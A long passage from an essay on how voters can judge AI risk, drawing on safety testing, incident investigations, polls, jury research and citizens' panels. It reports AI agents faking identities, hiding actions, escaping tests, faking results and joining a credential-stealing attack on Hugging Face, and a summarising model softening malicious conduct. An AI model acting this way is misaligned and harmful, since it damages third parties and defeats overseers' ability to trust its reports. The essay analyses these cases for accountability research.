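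The institute's roughly 100 employees seem competent. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale cost him a lot of money. A voter who applied Goldman's test of interests would find the sale reassuring.

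The institute's access is more limited. Companies let it test leading models before release, but they don't tell it how they trained the models. It has no regulatory power, so it can't order a company to fix a model or keep it off the market. But it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it might find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks.

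The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Some of its work also reaches the general public. Eastern Eye, for example, reported on tests in which AI systems created fake identities and hid what they were doing, although nobody had asked them to. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

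Secrecy is sensible when a finding could help someone make a weapon. During a reporter's visit, four of the institute's experts got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. Readers learned that such a failure is possible, but not which company was responsible, so they could not punish it or choose a safer product. The institute could give the company a fixed time to fix the fault and then publish the name, as security researchers often do with software.

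### An investigation by invitation

The main outside account of the attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from the research group METR. It is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models worth about $400,000. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

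OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They got most of their records on the second return visit. The investigators thought the return visits greatly improved the report, so much of its quality depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend the invitation.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The period it chose ended on 13 July, so the investigators didn't examine how agents broke into OpenAI's own systems later that month. They couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word.

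The investigators had one useful protection, because OpenAI agreed before they began that they could publish the terms of their work. They state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know whether the investigators thought the missing material mattered, though they still can't see it.

Wijk and colleagues also worried that if a report is very damaging, other companies may decide never to invite investigators. They admit that this concern affected their judgment while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their main conclusions. METR will also need access to future incidents, which OpenAI can refuse.

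Voters have more reason to believe the report's finding that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, because OpenAI could edit the report and had a strong motive to remove that finding. The absence of a finding is weaker evidence that something didn't happen, since the investigators may have lacked the records or the right to publish what they knew.

Readers on the web forum LessWrong disagreed about whether to call *Brief independent investigation* independent. One thought no other industry would use the word for a report the company could edit, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if necessary. Another said that even a limited report was much better than one from OpenAI alone.

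According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Most voters have probably heard of only one or two of them.

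### Scientific panels and compulsory audits

Panels of scientists do something closer to regular monitoring. Experts from many countries review research on the risks of advanced AI for the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The British government supports the work, and the report is free to read. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create its own 40-member scientific panel.

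Such panels depend mostly on research that others have published. They can't report what a company has kept secret or what the British institute has told only other agencies. They are also slow. The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, so a voter who wanted to understand the attack on Hugging Face that July would have found nothing about it there.

A panel is more useful for checking an alarm that someone else has raised. Bennett thinks the ideal of full coverage helps journalists recognise false alarms, even though they never achieve it. A patient review of the evidence could help people recognise false alarms about AI by showing whether a frightening incident fits a wider pattern.

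Yoshua Bengio, who leads the panel of scientists, also sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. The other scientists on his panel can disagree with him, but a warning from both bodies would still be weaker evidence for voters than warnings from two unconnected groups.

Legally required audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, could solve the problem of auditors needing an invitation, because a company couldn't refuse an audit after a bad experience. The law also has to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays. Companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the case of Arthur Andersen shows the danger of depending on a client for income. In 2000 the accounting firm earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Arthur Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then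 restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect audit firms.

An AI auditor could face the same temptation, particularly if only a few firms had the necessary skills and each depended on a few large developers. A state could reduce this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from an industry levy. It would also have to decide what to publish. A report that a company had followed its own safety plan would be useful to readers who knew what the plan contained, but others might take it to mean that the company's AI was safe, even if the plan was weak.

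### Whom Americans believe

An accurate warning is useless if people ignore whoever issues it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August, found that 11% trusted information from federal agencies a great deal or quite a bit, 33% a moderate amount, and 54% a little or not at all. The question covered what agencies tell people about the government, so it doesn't directly measure how Americans would respond to the results of an AI safety test.

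In the same poll, AP-NORC also asked about verification, which is closer to what a tester does. The table shows the share of people who said they were "extremely" or "very" likely to consider information factual if each group had verified it.

| Who verified the information | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| An academic institution | 43% | 41% | 39% |
| Federal agencies | 26% | 29% | 19% |
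| The media | 18% | 15% | 17% |
| A business | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| An AI bot or agent | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The public trusts scientists far more than any other group, although that trust has fallen 14 points since 2020. Trust in government agencies fell ten points in only two years. An American institute that tested AI models might therefore persuade more people if its scientists presented the results under their own names than if a government department announced them. If an AI slowdown relied on a new federal inspectorate to reassure the public, about four in five people would not be strongly inclined to believe the inspectorate at the start.

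AP-NORC's 13% figure for businesses suggests that an AI company's own assurances would persuade few people, but the poll didn't ask about AI companies by name, and people often feel differently about a particular firm than about business in general. Most people also hear about a tester's findings through the media, which score only slightly higher than businesses.

People may trust an institution to do a specific job even if they distrust it in general. In the same poll, 34% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications of election results, about three times the share who trusted information from federal agencies. Counting votes is a narrow task that both parties can watch. Testing whether a model gives out instructions for making weapons is also fairly narrow, so an inspection agency that did only this might earn more trust than one that advised on everything about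 AI.

Openness about methods could help too. In the poll, 71% said it was extremely or very important for factual information to come with an explanation of how it was gathered. METR's report would satisfy them if they read it, because it explains at length what the investigators could and couldn't see. But people's stated standards are a poor guide to their behaviour. In the experiments by van Antwerpen and colleagues, readers hardly reacted to a scientist's conflict of interest.

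People are also tired of alarms. In all, 64% said they had felt the need to limit their news about government and politics because of overload or fatigue, up from 59% in 2024. Zaller could take this as a reason to give people less news. Bennett could reply that they are tired of the kind of dramatic news that Zaller recommends. Either way, a tester that publicised every minor failure would soon lose its audience. It would do better to rate failures on a published scale of severity, as weather forecasters do with hurricanes.

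### Chatbots as explainers

Chatbots differ from other intermediaries because they answer a person's own question, at any hour and in as much detail as the person wants. This could make learning much easier. In 2026, 11% of Americans got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. The share who trusted such information a great deal or quite a bit was still only 7%, up from 3%, and AP-NORC found that only 20% thought it easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate. But 46% expected AI to make complicated problems easier to understand.

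Chatbots can teach people about politics. In randomised trials with about 2,900 people in Britain, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with ordinary internet searches. Both raised political knowledge by about the same amount, increasing belief in true statements and reducing belief in false ones. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots misinform voters. It also suggests that people who already know how to search the web may gain little accuracy from asking a chatbot, even if they save time.

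The experiment gave its participants a reason to ask, but a voter who has never wondered whether AI systems can resist shutdown won't ask a chatbot about it. Chatbots are therefore poor at alerting people to a risk, though they could be very useful to a monitoring citizen who has just learned of one.

The same ability to explain also makes chatbots persuasive. A 2025 AI Security Institute study, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive, such as extra training and instructions to pack in facts, also tended to make their claims less accurate. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg, who led that study, and other researchers reported that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

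These results don't contradict the trials of political knowledge, because a chatbot's effect depends on how its maker or user has set it up. The same model may inform people when it answers neutrally and mislead them when it is instructed to win them over. The person reading the answers usually can't see the instructions. If the debate over a slowdown became fierce, either side could use persuasive chatbots, and a voter who changed her mind after talking to one might feel better informed without being so.

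AI companies have a particular conflict of interest because people now use their products to learn about the dangers of those products. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI's agents were to blame for the attack on Hugging Face is asking a system that OpenAI trained. Training that rewards calm, agreeable answers might be enough to make a serious incident sound minor, even if OpenAI never told ChatGPT to lie.

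METR's investigation provides evidence of this kind of distortion. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the agent's behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the behaviour.

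The three specialists found no specific evidence that the model was lying, and changing its instructions improved the results somewhat. But they missed some of its errors for a while, even though they were checking its work and had the original records. An ordinary user who asks one question and reads one answer, without those records, is much less likely to notice a slant.

Researchers could test for this bias in public by writing questions about real incidents at several companies, agreeing on the answers from independent reports, and putting every question to every company's chatbot hundreds of times. If ChatGPT were gentler about OpenAI's failures than about Anthropic's, and Anthropic's Claude showed the opposite pattern, each company would probably be tilting its product in its favour, whether it meant to or not. Voters could then ask a rival's chatbot about a company's incidents. The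 comparison would miss a bias that all the companies shared, such as a tendency to treat rapid AI development as inevitable, so researchers would also need to compare the chatbots' answers with those of people outside the industry.

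## How juries handle complex expert testimony

Courts summon jurors whether or not they are curious about a subject, whereas chatbots explain AI only to people who ask. Jurors must listen to experts who contradict each other and then decide. Jury trials have long been a test of whether ordinary people can judge technical disputes, and researchers have studied juries closely since the 1950s.

Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, quotes the American lawyer Learned Hand, who pointed out in 1901 that jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, yet must choose between them. The lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup are a current example. Patients with the cancer non-Hodgkin's lymphoma blame the product, and experts for each side have interpreted studies of exposed rodents and of people with and without the disease. Some juries have found for the patient and others for the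 manufacturer, Monsanto. After one patient won, the judge said there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate.

### Why jurors pay attention

Somin, in *Jury Ignorance and Political Ignorance*, expects jurors to learn more and reason better than voters. A voter has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, while a juror is one of six to twelve people. Where the verdict must be unanimous, one juror can nearly always change the outcome by refusing to agree.

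The test for voters, whether q × p × B + E > C, also works for jurors. Courts remove jurors who have money at stake, so B must come from concern for other people. In 50 civil trials that researchers filmed in Arizona, the median award was $25,500. Suppose the right verdict is worth this much to the side that deserves to win, and a juror values a stranger's dollar at one cent, so B is $255. If she has a one in four chance of deciding the verdict, and listening carefully has a one in ten chance of correcting her vote, her expected return from listening is 0.1 × 0.25 × $255, or about $6.40. A voter who valued a stranger's dollar at the same rate stood to gain $5.67 from studying AI.

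A juror is 15 million times more likely than a voter to be decisive, but the verdict affects far fewer people, so their returns from learning are almost equal. The big difference is in what they give up to learn. A voter gives up 20 hours, whereas a juror has to sit in the courtroom anyway and gives up little by paying attention. Compulsory attendance may therefore explain more of jurors' diligence than the small size of the jury does, although jurors probably also care more about a person they can see than about an average stranger.

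Jurors also hear arguments they would never have looked for. In Friedman's account, voters don't know what they are missing, but in court each side pays a lawyer to point out what the other side left out, and the judge narrows the dispute to a few questions. Somin thinks these features explain why juries do fairly well overall. He finds juries weaker in unusually complex cases, including those with scientific evidence or complicated legal instructions.

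### Experiments with mock trials

Researchers can't alter the evidence in a real trial, so they stage mock trials. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a videotape in which two scientists gave evidence on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied the complexity of the expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mostly on what the expert said. Only 13 or 14 people saw each of the four versions, so the finding needs support from larger studies.

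Jurors also miss flaws in research. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. Each participant read about either a sound study or one with a single flaw: it had no control group, its groups differed in some other way that could explain the result, or the researcher's expectations could have influenced it. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two. A missing control group is probably the most familiar of these flaws, since 60% of American adults can say why an experiment needs one.

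Cross-examination and opposing experts are meant to expose such faults, but they do so unreliably. Hans describes an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera in which a second expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the first expert's research was good. In a study of fingerprint evidence, an opposing expert cancelled out the prosecution's evidence by saying that the print was too poor to use or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who explained how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes had less effect. A company might therefore be able to discredit a sound warning about AI just by presenting an expert who contradicted it.

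Jurors have particular trouble with statistics. Suppose a defendant's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and 1% of the population would match it by chance. Many people conclude that he is 99% likely to be guilty, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. If 10,000 people could have left the sample and there is no other evidence, about 100 innocent people would also match, so the chance that it came from the defendant is about 1%. The opposite error is to ignore the match because so many other people share it. If other evidence already made it 20% likely that the sample was his, the match raises that probability to 96%.

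People can make the same mistake about an AI model that has passed a safety test if they overlook how common dangerous models are.

Jurors' existing attitudes are also linked to how well they understand expert testimony. In a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, Hans and her colleagues found that jurors with more worries about science understood the evidence less well. Education doesn't necessarily reduce bias. On climate change, people who knew more science were more biased when they evaluated scientific information.

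### What real jurors do

Interviews and recordings show how jurors in real trials deal with experts. For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials in depth and found that they judged both the expert and the content of the testimony. But jurors may give a flattering account of their own reasoning, and few would admit that an expert's appearance swayed them.

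The Arizona recordings avoid this problem. The state lets jurors put written questions to witnesses through the judge, and *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) studied all 829 questions from the 50 trials, along with videotapes of the juries' deliberations. Only 15 of the 257 questions to experts concerned credentials or experience, and most were about the substance of the testimony. For example, a juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a passenger had hit his shoulder without knowing the passenger's weight or sitting position. About a third of the questions to experts concerned causes.

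Nearly half of the jurors' questions were attempts to check one account against something else, such as a safety code or a witness's behaviour at other times. Only 8% seemed intended to prove a point, although critics had feared that jurors who could ask questions would act like lawyers for one side. In the jury room, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

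These jurors look much more capable than the ones in Cooper's experiment who relied on credentials, but the two findings may be compatible. Cooper's jurors also relied on the content of testimony when they could follow it, and just over half of the Arizona trials concerned road accidents. The study includes only 22% of eligible trials because the lawyers and litigants in most of them refused to take part. The Arizona jurors asked no questions of more than half of the experts, perhaps because some testimony was already clear or was too confusing to question.

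The legal scholar Richard Lempert reviewed 13 long or technical trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, on subjects such as groundwater pollution, chemical trade secrets and the workings of markets. He judged that 11 of the verdicts were highly or moderately defensible, and he thought the lawyers and judges were largely to blame for the other two. In one, several people sued over asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. Their expert testified that the disease gets steadily worse, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury compensated everyone as though they would all become as ill as the sickest. In the other, the jury asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant, got a confusing answer and guessed wrong.

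Whenever laypeople choose between two advocates, they depend on each side to correct the other. The asbestos case shows how this can fail. A jury comparing the risks of AI would be misled in the same way if the side with the better argument did not present it.

### Juries compared with judges

If juries misunderstand technical evidence, the usual alternative is a judge, who may know no more science than they do. In the classic comparison, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in the 1950s how they would have decided cases that juries were hearing. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that the study covered 8,000 cases and that judge and jury agreed in 79% of personal injury trials. They agreed in 78% of criminal trials. In another 19% of criminal trials, the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury did not convict, and the reverse happened in only 3%.

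Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the trials, but they would have agreed in 61% even if their verdicts were unrelated, because the judges would have convicted in 83% and the juries convicted in about 67%. Agreement also doesn't prove that either side was right. Whenever judge and jury disagree about guilt, one of them must be wrong, so with 22% disagreement their error rates add up to at least 22%, and their average accuracy can't exceed 89%. It could be far lower if the same evidence misled both.

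Trials from 2000 and 2001 gave nearly the same result. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) used questionnaires from judges, lawyers and 3,626 jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Judge and jury agreed in just over 70% of more than 300 trials. Complexity explained little of the disagreement, whether judges or jurors rated it. Judges seemed to need less evidence to convict than juries did.

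Judges and juries disagree no more often in difficult cases than in easy ones. This finding is the most useful for a defender of juries, because difficult evidence that confused only jurors should cause more disagreement. But judges might be confused too, and the two would still agree if both trusted the more eminent expert whenever the testimony became too hard. These were also felony trials of all kinds, and most felony cases don't depend on a dispute between scientists.

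Some evidence suggests that judges share jurors' weaknesses. Only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology at university. State judges and law students rated studies on whether the death penalty deters murder more highly when the findings supported their own views. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera concludes that judges, lawyers and juries all evaluate the quality of expert evidence poorly. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, also question judges' ability to keep unsound testimony out of court, which is one of their duties. This evidence weakens the case for giving technical questions to educated generalists instead of laypeople, but it doesn't show that laypeople match specialists.

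### What helps jurors understand

The mock trial on mitochondrial DNA also tested several aids for jurors, who watched an hour of video in which two experts disagreed. Jurors understood the evidence better if they had a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, although both have helped in other studies. An hour of testimony may be too short for notes to matter.

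In an experiment covering 160 trials in 33 states, researchers randomly chose which juries could ask questions, and the jurors who could ask felt better informed. This doesn't show that they were better informed, and surveys about AI also suggest that people can feel informed without being so. Allowing questions added only about 34 minutes to an average trial in Arizona.

In the DNA study, jurors with less schooling began with a poorer understanding and gained the most from deliberating. Mixed juries also deliberated better than uniform ones in several experiments, which is one reason Hans opposes replacing ordinary jurors with a specially educated panel.

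Other aids change what the experts do. The legal scholar Shari Diamond, who led the Arizona study of questions, suggests that opposing experts testify one after the other, so that jurors can compare them while they remember both. According to Northwestern Law's *Professor Shari Diamond Examines the Interplay of Science and the Law*, the experts could also write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. A joint report would suit AI well, because Hinton and LeCun presumably agree about a great deal of computer science, and a voter who read their report could concentrate on their disagreements.

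Teaching jurors before a trial can also work, but the content of the lesson may be disputed. In one small study, a training film about patents greatly increased viewers' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the film favoured the patent office, and courts don't routinely show it. An official introduction to AI risk would draw similar accusations of bias from one side or both.

American judges can also appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. During the lawsuits over silicone breast implants in the 1990s, juries awarded millions of dollars to women who blamed the implants for immune system diseases. A federal judge then appointed four scientists to review the research, and in 1998 they reported that the evidence did not support the link. Their report went to every court hearing these claims, so the courts' conclusions about the link depended less on which experts each side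 had hired.

### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, had proposed something more ambitious in 1967. He thought that governments were making decisions about technology while scientists argued in public about the facts, mixing what they knew with what they wanted. His remedy became known as the science court. In 1976 a presidential advisory group that he chaired set out how it would work:

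1. Each side of a dispute appoints a scientist to argue its case.
2. Each of them lists the factual claims that the case depends on, and the other side accepts or challenges them.
3. The court publishes the claims that both accept.
4. The two sides argue over the rest and question each other in front of a panel of scientists, who come from neighbouring fields and have no stake in the dispute.
5. The panel publishes its findings, including what nobody yet knows, and makes no recommendation about policy.

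Laypeople would have no part in deciding the facts. They and their representatives would take the findings and decide what to do about them.

Critics doubted that facts could be separated so neatly from values. Whether a chemical is "safe" depends on how much risk people will accept, and whoever chooses the questions influences the answer. Critics also feared that the word "court" would make provisional findings look final, and that scientists arguing to win would hide weaknesses they would admit in an ordinary discussion. In 1977, Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota proposed a science court to settle a bitter dispute with farmers over the health effects of a high-voltage power line. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat.

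A science court for AI would avoid some of these difficulties if it kept to narrow questions, such as how often current models evade their safeguards, or how well current methods detect an AI that behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. It would also have a panel to judge between the two sides, which Rosenberg's 2023 project lacked, and the panel could reach findings even if neither advocate changed his mind.

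Neutral judges would be hard to find, though. Field's survey suggests that scientists in neighbouring fields would know little about the arguments for loss of control, but this is tolerable because they would hear those arguments on the panel. Conflicts of interest are a worse problem, since many computer scientists work for AI companies, get research money from them or hope to. An honest panel might report only that nobody knows whether a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, which is the most important question.

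In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through a process similar to a trial, in which two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth. In a 2024 test by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people judged debates between AI systems about stories they hadn't read. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without the debates. But the debaters could quote from the story, and each question had a known answer. Debates about AI policy involve predictions, which can't be checked in the same way.

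### From verdicts to AI policy

*What Juries Can't Do Well*, a study of juries as managers of risk, argues that the law should give juries only the tasks they have been shown to do well. There is good reason to think that judging risk in advance is a different task from judging it afterwards. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge over the winter in case of flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group heard the same facts but was also told that a flood had happened, and 57% of them thought the city was negligent for not having paid. Jurors almost always judge risk after the harm has happened. Voters have to judge AI risk in advance, when people in this experiment were much less willing to pay for a precaution, so juries' record on past accidents is weak evidence of how well the same people would judge a pause in AI development.

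The law also tells jurors how sure they must be. In a civil case, they find for the plaintiff if the claim is more likely true than false. If a jury had to decide whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and accepted the median AI researcher's estimate of a 10% chance, it would find for the AI companies. Most people would not take that as a reason to do nothing. Someone has to decide what level of risk justifies a slowdown, and expert testimony can't settle that.

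Some of the conditions that help juries would be difficult to reproduce for AI. Courts can dismiss a juror with a financial interest in the case, but everyone has a stake in AI. Judges are supposed to exclude unreliable experts before the jury hears them, while anyone can publish a theory about AI. Courts can also compel companies to hand over documents, whereas METR's investigators had to rely on what OpenAI chose to show them. Somin similarly doubts that jury-like bodies would do as well on broad policy, because they would lack the narrow question and some of the other features that make trials work.

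Separate juries also limit the damage from a mistake. The Roundup juries contradicted each other, so some may have been wrong about the science, but each verdict settled only one person's claim, and the next jury could look at the evidence again. There is no second case to compare with a single national decision to pause AI or carry on.

Other questions about AI are much more like the ones juries already handle, such as whether a company followed its own safety plan before it released a model, or whether its managers knew that agents had broken out of an earlier test. These questions concern past events, the answers are in records that a court can demand, and a jury could learn what it needed in a few days, as the Arizona juries did. If a dozen people who had never heard of a supply-chain attack can understand one after a week in court, the public has enough time to understand AI, but nobody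 requires voters to spend a week on it or arranges for them to hear both sides.

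## Citizens' panels that study an issue for everyone else

In a minipublic, a small group chosen by lot gets that week of study and then reports to everyone else. Organisers call the smaller ones citizens' juries and the larger ones citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on such assemblies, has counted more than 1,000 of them so far. A government could let a panel's judgement stand in for the public's, or voters could use the panel's report to improve their own judgement. There is much better evidence for the second use.

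### From the invitation to the report

Belgium held a panel on AI in early 2024, and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes each step. Most minipublics follow a similar plan:

1. The organisers posted invitations to 16,200 people picked at random, and 1,170 volunteered. The lottery stops campaigners and lobbyists from filling the room.
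2. They drew 60 of the volunteers so that the group resembled the country in region, language, age, sex and education. This corrects for the fact that some kinds of people volunteer more than others.
3. They paid each member €320 and provided interpreters, childcare and hotel rooms, so that people with little money or time could come.
4. Members questioned academics, business people and officials. As in a trial, they heard things they would never have looked for.
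5. Facilitators led discussions in small groups, to keep confident talkers from taking over.
6. Members drafted nine messages, voted on each and presented them to Belgian and European officials.

A member has much the same reason to pay attention as a juror, since one voice in 60 can change the result.

The second lottery corrects only for traits that the organisers set targets for. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes a Swiss assembly on AI held in November 2025. Organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 volunteered for the four days, and 40 took part. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, and the draw reduced their share to 37.5% in the assembly. The questionnaire also asked for opinions about AI, but the organisers set no targets for them. People who give up two weekends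 to discuss AI may well be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than their neighbours.

Small panels can also get the public's informed opinion wrong by chance. Suppose that 55% of a country would support a measure after studying it. A panel of 25 people chosen at random would have a majority in favour only about 69% of the time, and a panel of 151 about 89% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because members talk to each other and hear the same speakers. Running several panels separately would show whether they agree. Germany's "planning cells", which began in the 1970s, do this with groups of about 25 people studying the same question in parallel.

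### What members learn

The political scientist James Fishkin measures learning by giving a random sample of people the same questions before and after a weekend of briefings and discussion, a method he calls deliberative polling. About 300 people took part in the first such poll, on crime, in Manchester in 1994. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell reported that the share who knew Britain had a larger prison population than other western European countries rose from about 50% to 80%. Most surveys of public knowledge find far smaller gains over decades. However, the organisers made a gain more likely by supplying the briefing material, and a fact about prisons is much easier to learn than how to judge a forecast.

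Participants' opinions often change too. In eight deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. This shows that study can change opinions substantially, but not that the later opinions were better.

In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll* (2018), Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues rated discussions at EuroPolis, a 2009 deliberative poll with people from across the European Union, on how far speakers gave reasons and engaged with other people's. Some ordinary citizens met every standard, and members changed their opinions more often when speakers gave good reasons. But working-class members were less likely to contribute at a high standard. A panel can therefore match the population's makeup and still give educated members more influence over its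 report.

Discussion without these safeguards can make judgement worse. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs into separate groups, with no experts to question and no facilitator. After discussing climate change and two other issues, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

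There is less evidence on technical subjects, but British Columbia provides one impressive case. In 2004, 160 residents spent eleven months studying voting systems, a dry and mathematical subject. They attended lectures, held public hearings and compared how different systems turn votes into seats, then voted 146 to 7 to recommend a form of proportional representation. They could study working examples in other countries, which a panel on pausing AI would not have.

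### One page for every voter in Oregon

Oregon has tested whether a panel can teach people who didn't take part in it. The state's Citizens' Initiative Review convened 20 to 24 voters for four or five days to study a measure on the ballot. The panelists heard each side of the campaign present its case, questioned independent experts, and wrote a one-page statement of the main facts and the arguments for and against. The state printed the statement in the pamphlet it mails to every household with a registered voter. Reviews ran in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, paid for mainly by private donors.

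About four in ten voters knew of the review by election day in 2010, and slightly more than half did in 2012 and 2014. This is a good result for something so new, but about half the electorate had never heard of it, even though every household received a free page.

One of the first measures, Measure 73, imposed longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and drunk driving. It was popular, but the panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues reported an experiment on it in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018). About two thirds of the voters who hadn't seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those asked to read it. So people sometimes accept a panel's verdict against their first inclination.

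Measure 73 still passed with 57% of the vote, although most of the panel had opposed it. If readers at home reacted as strongly as readers in the experiment, and nothing else changed opinion, this result would mean that about a third of voters had read the statement. The panel narrowly favoured a medical marijuana measure that year, but voters rejected it.

The effect on knowledge is better established. *Deliberative Panels as a Source of Public Knowledge* (Gastil et al., 2023) combined ten experiments involving 10,872 registered voters, some of whom had read a statement by a panel like Oregon's. With few exceptions, reading the statement made voters' answers to factual questions about the measure more accurate. A one-page statement takes a few minutes to read, which is little enough time for the voter who values a stranger's dollar at one cent.

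### Whether people accept a verdict they dislike

Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 European countries for *Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected Through Sortition* (2023). Telling respondents what most of their fellow citizens thought about an issue increased support for an assembly only among those who shared the majority's view. Much of the enthusiasm for assemblies may therefore come from people who assume that ordinary citizens would agree with them.

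What the government does afterwards also affects public support. For *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked 3,102 Belgians to react to imaginary decisions. Respondents supported the political system more when the government adopted all of a panel's recommendations, and less when it ignored the panel, than when politicians decided alone. A government that convenes a panel on AI as a gesture could therefore lose public trust.

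### Trusted proxies or blind deference

The political theorists Mark Warren, John Gastil and Michael MacKenzie think citizens can reasonably rely on a panel's judgment on some issues. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015), Warren and Gastil point out that nobody has time to study every issue, so everyone has to trust someone. Politicians want votes, campaigners want to win and experts may have careers at stake, but panel members are ordinary people who have studied the question and have nothing to gain. MacKenzie and Warren call them "trusted information proxies". They also suggest using panels when a technology is new and most people don't yet have opinions about it, to show officials how the public would probably react once it understood the subject.

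The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel's verdict should not settle what the rest of the public does, because people who adopt it without knowing the reasons for it defer blindly, much as they would under rule by experts. Random selection doesn't help, because it makes members resemble the public only at the start. By the end they have learned things that other people haven't, and their opinions may differ as a result. A verdict that filters out the public's ignorance therefore can't also mirror what the public thinks now.

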